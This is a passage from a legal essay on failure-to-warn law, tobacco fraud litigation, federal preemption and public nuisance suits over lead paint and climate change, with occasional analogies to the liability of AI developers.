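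The *Anderson* majority still saw a difference between strict liability and negligence. If a company's own tests suggest that its product is safe but the prevailing science indicates that it is dangerous, the company might reasonably trust its own results and so avoid liability for negligence. Under strict liability, it would still be liable for failing to warn, because the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in part, doubted that the difference mattered much in practice. He also wanted to bar companies that actually knew of a danger from defending themselves with evidence of what the rest of the industry knew.

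In 1998 the American Law Institute sided with *Feldman* and *Anderson* in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. Under the official comments, sellers are responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. The Restatement is not binding law, but most states now have some version of this rule. They differ on details such as who must prove what was knowable.

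### What makes a warning adequate

In the 1960s, three manufacturers put labels on their insulation that failed to warn workers properly. The labels stated that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful", and advised workers to avoid breathing the dust and to wear respirators if ventilation was inadequate. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that the labels did not mention cancer or death. It called the advice not to breathe the dust "black humor" because insulation workers had no way to follow it. The labels might also have alerted the contractors who bought the insulation but not the workers who used it.

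An adequate warning has to convey how serious the danger is and give people advice they can follow, in a form likely to reach them. Rare risks may need a warning too. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which the judges in both *Borel* and *Anderson* relied on, a manufacturer sold a polio vaccine that gave about one person in a million the disease. The company considered the risk too small to mention. The court rejected this purely statistical approach because someone facing possible death or paralysis might want to choose whether to take the vaccine. But if a manufacturer warns about everything, people may miss the most important danger. The *Anderson* majority worried that companies would escape liability with broad and practically useless warnings if any warning were a complete defense.

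Sellers need not warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. The asbestos companies argued that the danger of the dust was obvious, while also insisting that they could not have foreseen it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument because Borel, the plaintiff, knew that the dust was unpleasant and probably bad for him but did not know that it could kill him. Courts expect more of trained users. In 2008 the California Supreme Court adopted the sophisticated-user defense, under which a manufacturer need not warn people who already know or should know of a hazard. The plaintiff in that case, an air-conditioning technician, said he had inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant. The manufacturers argued that his training should have covered this danger.

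The plaintiff also has to show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. Borel testified, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it." Such testimony is easy to give after an injury, and many plaintiffs die before they can testify. Some courts therefore presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning, and require the manufacturer to produce evidence otherwise, such as that the user smoked beside a sign forbidding it. New Jersey adopted this heeding presumption in a 1993 asbestos case, *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* A manufacturer that blamed the employer had to show that the employer would have ignored the warning or kept it from the workers. Other states leave the burden with the plaintiff.

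Even an adequate warning does not excuse a design that could reasonably have been made safer. A manufacturer that could fit a guard over a machine's blade at modest cost cannot attach a warning sticker instead. The Restatement took this position in 1998 because users may forget or misunderstand a warning, and bystanders may never see it. Jurors still have to judge whether the safer design was realistic. Under the New Jersey Courts' model instructions, they decide whether it was reasonable in the circumstances and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

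### When a supplier can rely on someone else

Manufacturers of prescription drugs ordinarily warn doctors rather than patients, because a doctor can weigh a drug's risks against a particular patient's illness and the patient cannot get the drug without a prescription. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary. In Feldman's case, the company had a duty to warn her doctor, who was her father. The rule makes less sense when no doctor considers the individual patient, as in *Davis*, where people received the polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic. The manufacturer therefore had to make sure the warning reached them.

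Outside medicine, a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass on warnings. The asbestos manufacturers tried to shift their duty to insulation contractors in this way, but the Fifth Circuit held that an intermediary's presence does not by itself relieve the seller of the duty to warn. The result could have been different if a contractor had received an adequate warning and deliberately ignored it.

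The California Supreme Court considered a longer supply chain in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric brokered the sale of asbestos from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, which used it in pipe. A supply company bought the pipe and sold it to the firm where William Webb worked (La Fetra, 2016, *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine*). Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the pipe and later developed mesothelioma. A jury awarded him $900,000 against Special Electric, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

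Special Electric argued that it did not need to explain the dangers of asbestos to one of the oldest and largest companies in the business (National Law Review, *California Supreme Court Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Defense*, 2016). The California court accepted the general principle, which the American Law Institute's *California Adopts Restatement's Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* traces to both the second and third Restatements. To use this defense, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), a supplier must either adequately warn its immediate customer or sell to a sophisticated one that it knows is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. It must also reasonably rely on that customer to warn the people who will use the finished product.

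The judges agreed on this rule but split five to two over how to apply it, as Appellate Strategist's *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (2016) notes. The majority reinstated the verdict. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but the trial evidence did not establish that it knew the type Special Electric supplied was more dangerous, or that Special Electric had actually relied on it to warn anyone. There was also evidence that a Special Electric salesperson had told customers this type was safer than others. An AI developer that sells access to its model through deployers may face the same questions about what each deployer knew and was likely to pass on.

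### Warnings and recalls after a sale

Section 2(c) concerns warnings at the time of sale. Companies often learn of a danger later, as the makers of Declomycin did when doctors began to write in. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. That requires all four of these conditions:

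1. The seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Declomycin would have met most of these conditions. Its manufacturer knew which profession prescribed the drug, and its representatives already visited doctors. A letter could have led doctors to choose another antibiotic for the next child, though it could not have helped teeth that had already formed. By contrast, a manufacturer of insulation installed thirty years earlier might not know who was about to remove it. The burden of warning is lighter for a company that keeps accounts for its users or runs its product online.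 Some states have no general post-sale duty to warn, and others apply a version that differs from section 10.

The duty to recall is narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins a voluntary recall and carries it out carelessly. A recall usually costs much more than a warning letter, and the Institute thought regulators were generally better able than juries to decide when one was worthwhile. Statutes can also require sellers to report dangers even if no one has been injured.

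### What a plaintiff must prove

In a typical American failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff needs to prove that:

- the defendant supplied the product, and the plaintiff was someone whom it could foreseeably injure;
- the defendant knew of the risk, or should have known of it from available science or reasonable testing (some states require the defendant to disprove this);
- the risk was not obvious or already known to people like the plaintiff;
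- the defendant gave no adequate warning to the user, or to an intermediary it could reasonably rely on;
- an adequate warning would probably have prevented the injury, with the help of the heeding presumption in some states;
- the plaintiff suffered physical harm; and
- for a post-sale claim, a reasonable seller would have issued a warning after learning of the danger.

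## Tobacco, 1953–2009: from missing warnings to proven fraud

Smokers found most of these points very hard to prove against cigarette companies. The first lung cancer suits reached American courts in 1954, and for about forty years no company paid a smoker any damages. The companies' position collapsed in the 1990s, when internal papers came out showing that they had privately accepted what they were denying in public.

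### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that 44 percent of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. Studies of hospital patients had already linked lung cancer to heavy smoking. The presidents of five cigarette companies met that month and jointly hired a public relations firm. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), which describes the evidence from a fraud trial, they agreed not to compete by suggesting that their own brands were less risky. A planning memo from the firm ruled out any claim that filters or better tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

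Fourteen companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers on January 4, 1954. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the sponsors believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They pledged to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a respected scientist and a board of advisers with no stake in the industry. They did not expressly promise to publish the results or to warn anyone if the results were bad.

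In January 1954 some scientists doubted the link, so parts of the advertisement were a one-sided account of a real dispute. But the companies kept calling the link an open question for more than forty years.

Lawyers for later plaintiffs argued that the advertisement had created a legal duty, because a person with no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tugboat had run aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. Similarly, under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who undertakes a service necessary for someone's protection is liable for physical harm if they perform it carelessly and either increase the risk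 or cause the other person to rely on them. On this theory, the cigarette companies had undertaken to investigate the danger and inform the public, and smokers had kept smoking while they waited for the answer.

Courts mostly did not accept the argument that the companies had assumed a legal duty by pledging "aid and assistance" to research. In 1996 the Minnesota Supreme Court let Blue Cross, a health insurer suing alongside the state, pursue consumer-protection and antitrust claims but not its claim that the companies had breached an assumed duty. Federal appeals courts later rejected suits by union health funds, largely because the funds' losses were too indirect. The pledge's vagueness also hurt the argument, since "aid and assistance" could mean almost anything. The argument would be stronger against a company, such as an AI developer, that had promised to run a particular safety test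 and report the result. The advertisement containing the pledge was much more useful to plaintiffs as evidence of fraud.

### Why early smokers lost

A smoker who sued in the 1950s or 1960s had to show that the company could have known of the danger without also showing that the smoker knew of it. In 1960 a Florida jury decided that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's fatal lung cancer but that the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. In 1962 a Pittsburgh jury agreed that smoking had caused Otto Pritchard's cancer but found that he had assumed the risk, meaning he had knowingly chosen to face it. An appeals court found fault with the jury instructions on assumption of risk, but Pritchard's case, like Green's, ended without any payment.

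The common-knowledge rule, under which sellers need not warn of familiar dangers, gave the companies another defense. Under an official comment to section 402A of the Restatement, published in 1965, good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. Companies could tell a jury both that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer and that everybody knew it might. These positions can be reconciled, since people can be aware of a suspected risk before scientists confirm it. But people who vaguely knew that smoking was unhealthy did not necessarily know how likely it was to kill them or how hard it would be to stop, and the best evidence about addiction was in the companies' files.

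The companies could also outspend any individual plaintiff. They contested every motion, took long depositions and refused to settle. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company had won its cases by making plaintiffs spend all their money.

### Cipollone and the federal label

Congress unintentionally gave the companies a further defense. From January 1966, every cigarette pack sold in the United States had to carry a notice that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1969 law strengthened the words to "is dangerous". It also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. The companies argued that this provision preempted, or overrode, injury suits under state law as well as state regulations.

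Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and sued three cigarette manufacturers in 1983, the year before she died of lung cancer. The jury found that one of them, Liggett, had failed to give adequate warnings before 1966. It also found that Cipollone was 80 percent responsible for her own injuries, so her estate received nothing. Her husband received $400,000 because Liggett had breached express warranties, which are factual claims or promises that form part of a sale. The jury rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims.

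In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven justices agreed that the 1965 statute, which had created the first label, only stopped regulators and legislatures from requiring different warnings and did not preempt any injury suits. The justices split over the broader 1969 wording. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, asked whether the legal duty behind each claim was a state requirement about smoking and health that applied to advertising or promotion.

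| Claim | Duty behind it | Preempted for conduct after 1969? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Include more or clearer warnings in advertising or promotion | Yes |
| Negligent testing or research | Take care in work unrelated to advertising or promotion | No |
| Neutralizing the federal warning | Avoid advertisements that play down the danger | Yes |
| Breach of express warranty | Keep a promise the company chose to make | No |
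| Fraud by false statement | Do not deceive | No |
| Fraud by concealment | Disclose important facts through channels other than advertising | No |
| Conspiracy to defraud | Do not agree with others to deceive | No |

The third claim failed because banning cheerful advertisements that undercut a warning is the converse of requiring one. The warranty claim survived because the company had imposed the obligation on itself. Stevens gave the example of a manufacturer that promises to pay a smoker's medical bills if she gets emphysema. So although the assumed-duty argument has weaknesses, a company that makes a definite promise to its buyers may have to keep it even when a statute protects it from other claims.

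Stevens gave two main reasons for allowing the fraud claims to proceed. First, the duty not to deceive applies to sellers of everything, so it is not "based on smoking and health". Second, a rule against deliberate lies sets the same standard in every state, so it does not threaten the national uniformity that Congress wanted, as juries might if they disagreed about how strong a warning should be. Congress had also preserved the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deceptive cigarette advertising, which suggested that Congress had not meant to excuse fraud. Stevens's example of a concealment claim that would survive was one based on a state law requiring companies to disclose health facts to a government agency.

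Three justices would have preempted none of the claims, and two would have preempted all of them, so six voted against the main warning claims and seven voted to allow the fraud claims. Both groups accused Stevens of inconsistency. They argued that if fraud rests on a general duty not to deceive, then failure to warn rests on a general duty to inform customers of known risks, and either both claims should be preempted or neither should. Stevens conceded that these objections had some appeal, but replied that the aim was to follow Congress's purpose rather than to achieve "theoretical elegance". The distinction is hard to defend logically, but it has a practical use, because a company can comply with a ban on lying without knowing what each state's juries will consider an adequate warning.

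The Cipollones' son, who had taken over the case, dropped it a few months after the ruling, when the law firm no longer wanted to bear the cost of another trial. But later smokers knew from the ruling that they needed to prove deception. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to state consumer-protection law, allowing smokers in Maine to sue over the marketing of "light" cigarettes.

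### Preemption after Monsanto v. Durnell

Companies in other industries have since made more use of the half of *Cipollone* that protects them. John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, alleging that about 20 years of using the weedkiller Roundup had caused his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

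The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved labels without a cancer warning. Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited *Cipollone* for the point that injury law can impose "requirements", and concluded that Durnell's claim would require a label different from the federally required one.

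Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the pesticide statute itself prohibits labels that lack necessary warnings. On that view, Missouri law enforced the same standard as federal law, and the EPA's approval of a label did not create a separate requirement. The majority thought this would leave manufacturers liable for using the label the agency had told them to use. But the majority's position depends on the agency learning of new dangers promptly. Kavanaugh pointed out that manufacturers must give the EPA new information about harmful effects or face civil and criminal penalties, and that anyone can petition the agency to change a label.

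Experts told NPR that the ruling could sharply narrow Monsanto's liability in tens of thousands of cases, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. The decision concerned what a label must contain and left open whether a buyer could sue over lies told elsewhere. Because it rested on the wording of one statute and on a detailed federal approval process, it would not by itself protect an AI developer. Congress could, however, write a similar clause into a law preempting state AI rules.

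### How the documents came out

In the late 1980s Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky, reviewed old papers for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In May 1994 an anonymous sender delivered a box of the papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to get them back, but the California courts refused, and in 1995 the university put them on the internet.

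One document in the box was a confidential 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Weeks before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The leak came from one company, but Minnesota, which sued the industry with Blue Cross in 1994, obtained roughly 35 million pages from several companies through pretrial discovery. The companies withheld many other pages, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them out of evidence so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a scientist cannot make a laboratory result privileged by sending a copy to the legal department.

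The companies had gone further and had lawyers help choose and supervise research. Some projects were meant to produce favorable results and expert witnesses for court. If every report from such a project counted as legal advice, a company could hide any unwelcome finding by having a lawyer commission the study.

Minnesota relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses attorney-client privilege for communications it used to further a crime or fraud. The client's purpose matters more than the lawyer's. A company can ask its lawyers whether it is liable for an old mistake and keep the privilege even if the answer is yes, but it loses the privilege if it uses them to help it keep deceiving customers. Before a court can examine the disputed papers privately, the plaintiff must offer enough independent evidence of the fraud to justify the review.

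Plaintiffs had tried to use the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege before, with less success. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin found that it applied in a New Jersey smoking case and wrote that the tobacco industry might be the king of concealment and disinformation. The Third Circuit threw out his order, and it removed him from the case because the remark made him appear biased. In Minnesota, a court-appointed reviewer sorted the disputed papers into categories and examined samples, and the trial judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene in April 1998, and a congressional committee published the papers online that month.

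The Minnesota trial had begun in January. On May 8, just before the jury was to start deliberating, the companies agreed to pay the state $6.1 billion and Blue Cross $469 million. They also agreed to keep their documents open to the public, so lawyers elsewhere could use them without repeating years of discovery.

### The settlement and the Florida smokers

State governments had an advantage over Rose Cipollone because they could argue that a state had never chosen to smoke. They sued for what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Four states, including Minnesota, settled separately for about $40 billion in total. On November 23, 1998, the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years,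 accept limits on marketing and dissolve the trade groups that had run their joint research and publicity. They did not admit wrongdoing. The states gave up their claims, but individual smokers could still sue.

The pediatrician Howard Engle and other smokers started a class action in 1994 that covered about 700,000 Floridians. In July 2000 a jury ordered the tobacco companies to pay the class $145 billion in punitive damages, then the largest award in American history. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out the award as excessive and ruled that the smokers' circumstances differed too much for a single case. It also let former class members rely on several of the jury's findings in their own suits, including that nicotine is addictive, that the companies sold defective cigarettes and that they concealed information about the dangers.

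By most counts, about 8,000 smokers or their families then sued individually. Each still had to prove addiction, a smoking-related disease and the amount of the loss. In 2015 the companies settled some 400 cases in federal court for $100 million, or about $250,000 each on average. They also argued that treating all cigarettes as defective amounted to a ban, which would conflict with Congress's decision to keep cigarettes legal. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument in 2017. But in 2022 the Florida Supreme Court sided with the companies, holding that a smoker claiming fraudulent concealment must prove reliance on a misleading statement, not just that the industry hid its research.

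### The racketeering case

In 1999 the federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade groups under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which did not require it to prove that any particular smoker had believed the companies. Congress passed RICO in 1970 mainly to fight organized crime, but the law also allows civil suits. It prohibits conducting an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering, which can include mail and wire fraud. The government argued that the companies, their trade groups and their agents formed an informal enterprise to make money by deceiving smokers.

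Under this theory, the government had to prove a scheme to defraud. Each letter, press release or broadcast that advanced the scheme could then count as a separate act of racketeering, even if it contained nothing false. Two such acts can make a pattern, and the government alleged 148. The D.C. Circuit counted 108 in the trial judge's findings.

Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had:

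- falsely denied that smoking causes disease;
- falsely denied that nicotine and smoking are addictive;
- falsely denied that they manipulated nicotine levels to keep people addicted;
- falsely presented light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful;
- falsely denied marketing to young people;
- falsely denied that secondhand smoke causes disease; and
- suppressed research and documents to keep the public from learning the truth and to protect themselves in court.

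The government failed on one important point. Kessler was not persuaded that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell feasible, less hazardous cigarettes.

Much of the evidence showed the industry contradicting in public what it said in private. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies. Two years earlier, the company's head of research had given him information to the contrary. William Farone, a scientist there for 18 years, testified that he had never met a colleague who said that smoking did not cause disease. In 1978 British American Tobacco recorded in a memo that most habitual smokers who switched to a weaker brand would compensate by taking in more smoke, but the industry continued to sell weaker brands as a healthier choice. The vice president for public relations at the Tobacco Institute,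 one of the industry's trade groups, warned its president that a court might find their basic position false or misleading.

The companies objected that Kessler had combined what different employees knew and treated it as the knowledge of the company as a whole. If a scientist knows that a product is dangerous and a spokesperson who has never seen the research calls it safe, it is not obvious that anyone has lied. The appeals judges also doubted this idea of "collective intent" and held that particular people, such as those who made or approved the statement, must have intended to deceive. But they allowed a court to infer that intent from circumstances. If a company's researchers repeatedly reach a conclusion, its employees accept it in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly denies it, the court can infer that the executive knew better, even without proof that the executive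 received any particular memo. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough to establish intent.

The judges also rejected two arguments much like those that had helped defeat individual smokers. The companies claimed that their denials could not matter because the public already knew smoking was dangerous. The court replied that a false statement is material if a reasonable buyer would consider its subject important, even if the buyer would not believe the statement. On secondhand smoke, the companies pointed out that scientists had not reached a consensus until 1986. But the companies' own research had revealed the hazard in the 1970s, and denying what they knew could be fraud even if outside experts were still undecided. Liability for failure to warn, by contrast, depends on what an expert in the field should have known.

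The fraud findings covered decades in which every cigarette pack carried a federal warning. That warning protected the companies from many claims that they should have told smokers more, but it did not entitle them to contradict it. Publicly denying risks they privately knew about was a wrong separate from any failure to warn, and the printed warning did not excuse it. Lying to customers had always been fraud, but now a court had compared fifty years of the industry's scientific public relations with its research files and found a fraud on the public as a whole.

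The remedies were modest by comparison. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005, during the trial, that a judge in a civil RICO case can only prevent and restrain future violations. Kessler therefore ordered the companies to stop making false statements about cigarettes, drop words such as "light" and "low tar", publish corrections and give the public access to documents from the litigation. She refused to make them pay for a national program to help people quit, appoint a monitor, or make the companies publish all the health and safety information in their files. In May 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling but dismissed the trade groups from the case and sent four parts of the order back to the district court.

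The first corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, 11 years after Kessler's ruling. The companies had challenged the wording for years. That April, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017), the appeals court rejected part of an introduction to the statement on light cigarettes because it implied that the companies had sold these cigarettes deceptively in the past. Under RICO, the correction could tell smokers the truth about light cigarettes but could not punish the companies for having hidden it. Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies* reproduces the text of the corrections, each of which begins "A Federal Court has ordered", followed by the companies' names.

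## Lead paint and climate change, 2000–2026: promoting a product while knowing its harm

Smokers who sued usually knew whose cigarettes they had smoked, but a child with lead poisoning seldom knows whose lead caused it. Her bedroom window frame may have ten coats of paint from the past century, made with several companies' pigments, and the cans that would identify them are gone. A failure-to-warn plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied the product, so the child usually has no case against any manufacturer. Tracing harm to a supplier is even harder with climate change, because carbon dioxide from every car and power plant mixes in the atmosphere.

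Some courts offer a partial solution, market-share liability, which makes each manufacturer of an interchangeable product pay in proportion to its sales. California's highest court adopted it in 1980 for a pregnancy drug, but courts in other states, including Rhode Island, rejected it.

State and local governments turned instead to public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a foul-smelling pig farm. The governments treated all the lead paint in a state's buildings as a single hazard, so they had to prove only that each company had contributed substantially to it. They also sought a different remedy, abatement, in which a court orders the defendants to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. Abatement doesn't require proof of what a particular child has lost, and the work can begin before more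 children get sick.

### Rhode Island rejects the theory

Rhode Island's attorney general sued eight former makers of lead pigment and their trade group, the Lead Industries Association, in 1999. Only the public nuisance claim went to trial, and the first jury deadlocked. Before the second trial, the state dropped its claims for negligence, strict liability and misrepresentation while trying unsuccessfully to have a judge decide the case without a jury. The trial judge excluded all evidence about whether any particular building contained lead paint. In February 2006, after a four-month trial, the jury found Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium Holdings liable. It was the first American jury to hold pigment makers liable for a public nuisance.

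The Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc.* (2008). Chief Justice Frank Williams wrote that the trial judge should have dismissed the claim at the outset because two of its elements were missing.

One was a public right, which the court limited to resources that everyone shares, such as air, water and public roads. Pollution that stops a hundred landowners from using a stream is not a public nuisance unless it also interferes with a public right, for example by closing a public beach. A child's right not to be poisoned at home belongs to that child, and the court held that thousands of such rights do not add up to a public one. The state's former health director had testified that lead paint poisoned at least 37,363 Rhode Island children between 1993 and 2004.

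The other missing element was control. The companies had sold the pigment decades earlier and could not go into people's homes to remove it. Landlords had that access, and the legislature had already made them responsible for removing it.

The court did not decide whether the companies had behaved unreasonably or caused the poisonings. It said that claims against manufacturers over unsafe products belonged under product liability law, where the tracing problem would have returned. The judges accepted that this left some wrongs without a full remedy, but they worried that a looser rule would let governments sue the maker of almost any harmful product without meeting the requirements of product liability.

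An AI developer would have more trouble arguing that it lacked control over its product when the harm occurred. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change or withdraw it on the day it causes harm, which a pigment maker could not do. The company could still argue that a private conversation with one user does not affect a public right.

### ConAgra and the actual-knowledge test

Santa Clara County, California, sued over lead paint in 2000, and nine other cities and counties later joined the suit. After a 2013 trial without a jury, a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead hazards. ConAgra had never sold paint but was the legal successor to Fuller, a West Coast paint maker. The judge found two other companies, Atlantic Richfield and DuPont, not liable.

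In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment. The court described liability for public nuisance as quite different from failure to warn. The governments had to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this use was hazardous. Making lead paint or selling it without a warning was not enough. The court called knowingly promoting a hazardous use "far more egregious" than failing to warn.

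Constructive knowledge was therefore not enough. A judge could infer actual knowledge from circumstances, but only if those circumstances showed that the company "must have known" of the danger, not merely that it "should have known".

The best evidence against Sherwin-Williams came from its own internal magazine, which in 1900 called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and noted that it tended to crumble off painted surfaces. In 1910 Congress considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead products, which a lawyer for the leading paint manufacturers opposed, partly because the label would frighten consumers. In 1914 an official of the manufacturers' association published a speech calling white lead dust in a room "very dangerous" to the people there. The Lead Industries Association told its members in the early 1930s that children were often poisoned by chewing painted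 toys, cradles and woodwork. At a 1937 conference on lead poisoning, the association's head asked attendees not to discuss what they had learned, to avoid bad publicity.

The companies replied that they were being judged in hindsight. One of their experts testified that doctors did not recognize until 1974 that household dust exposed children to lead. Nobody could measure lead in blood before the 1930s, so the companies could not have known that very low levels do damage. The court answered that a company did not need to know the exact route or dose, only that interior lead paint posed a significant risk of serious harm to children. By the same reasoning, a developer could have actual knowledge that its chatbot encourages self-harm before anyone understands what triggers the behavior.

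The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the court had used hindsight to turn a general awareness that lead was toxic into knowledge of a particular danger to children. The objection is stronger for Fuller than for Sherwin-Williams, which had printed the warning itself. For Fuller's knowledge before the 1930s, the court relied mainly on the inference that an industry leader must have heard about the hearing and the speech. The speaker in 1914 had also said he believed that decorators had largely switched to lead-free paint for walls and ceilings, which could have reassured a manufacturer. Inferring a company's knowledge from what its industry generally knew comes close to finding constructive knowledge, even if the court called it actual knowledge.

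Promotion was harder to prove than the governments had expected. They had collected hundreds of advertisements, but many were for exterior paint, did not identify a lead paint, or came from hardware stores unconnected to Fuller. The court disregarded an expert who counted all of Fuller's advertisements as promoting lead. Other advertisements recommended lead paint for indoor use, including some from the trade association's campaigns. In 1938 the association persuaded window and door manufacturers to put labels featuring white lead and other high-grade paint on 20 million of their products.

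The companies also claimed that the First Amendment protected their advertising. The judges reasoned that recommending a paint for interiors implies that it is safe to use indoors. If the company knew it was unsafe, the advertisement was misleading, and the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. An advertisement could therefore count against a company even if it contained no statement about health. A developer that markets a chatbot as a companion for teenagers might face a similar argument.

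The court found too little evidence that the promotions had led people to use lead paint in homes built after 1950, so it sent the case back for a smaller award. According to the County of Santa Clara, a trial judge then set the fund at $409 million. The supreme courts of California and the United States declined to hear the case. The companies settled in July 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter of the original order. Schneyer (2019) reported for Reuters that they agreed to pay over six years and admitted no wrongdoing. In exchange for the lower sum, the local governments no longer had to spend the money within four years and could also use it to clean up newer homes and exterior paint, according to the county's settlement announcement.

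In their unsuccessful petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, the companies complained that California had made them pay without proof that they had caused any identifiable injury or that anyone had relied on their advertisements (ConAgra, 2018). Both complaints are largely accurate, and both are reasons why governments like public nuisance claims. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, appellate courts in every other jurisdiction to consider the issue had ruled the other way. But the decision remains a precedent in California, which has included a public nuisance claim in its suit against OpenAI.

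### What Exxon's scientists projected

Lawyers suing over climate change have much more detailed evidence of what one company, Exxon, knew. In 2015 journalists published internal memos in which Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since 1977. Most later accounts discussed the wording of these documents, but *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked the numbers in them.

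"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Seven of the internal documents and five of the papers, dated 1977 to 2003, contained projections of future temperatures. There were 16 projections in all, because some documents gave separate figures for high and low emissions. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the 16, and had taken the others from outside research.

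The researchers converted the old graphs into data and compared each projection with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They did this in two ways. The simpler comparison was of warming per decade. But a good climate model can give a bad forecast if its user guesses wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The second comparison corrected for this by asking how much warming each model produced for a given increase in trapped heat:

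implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (ΔT ÷ ΔF)

ΔT is the change in temperature, and ΔF is the change in the heat that human activity traps, in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 more watts per square meter. A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the measurements by no more than the statistical margin of error.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it covered, ten of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second. The researchers' headline range of 63 to 83 percent spans these four results. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists' forecasts.

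A projection can pass such a test merely because its margin of error is wide, so the researchers also gave each one a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no warming)

A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than assuming constant temperatures scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent on the simple comparison, while the forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. A projection in a 1982 Exxon briefing, marked proprietary and for authorized company use only, scored 82 percent but narrowly failed the accuracy test.

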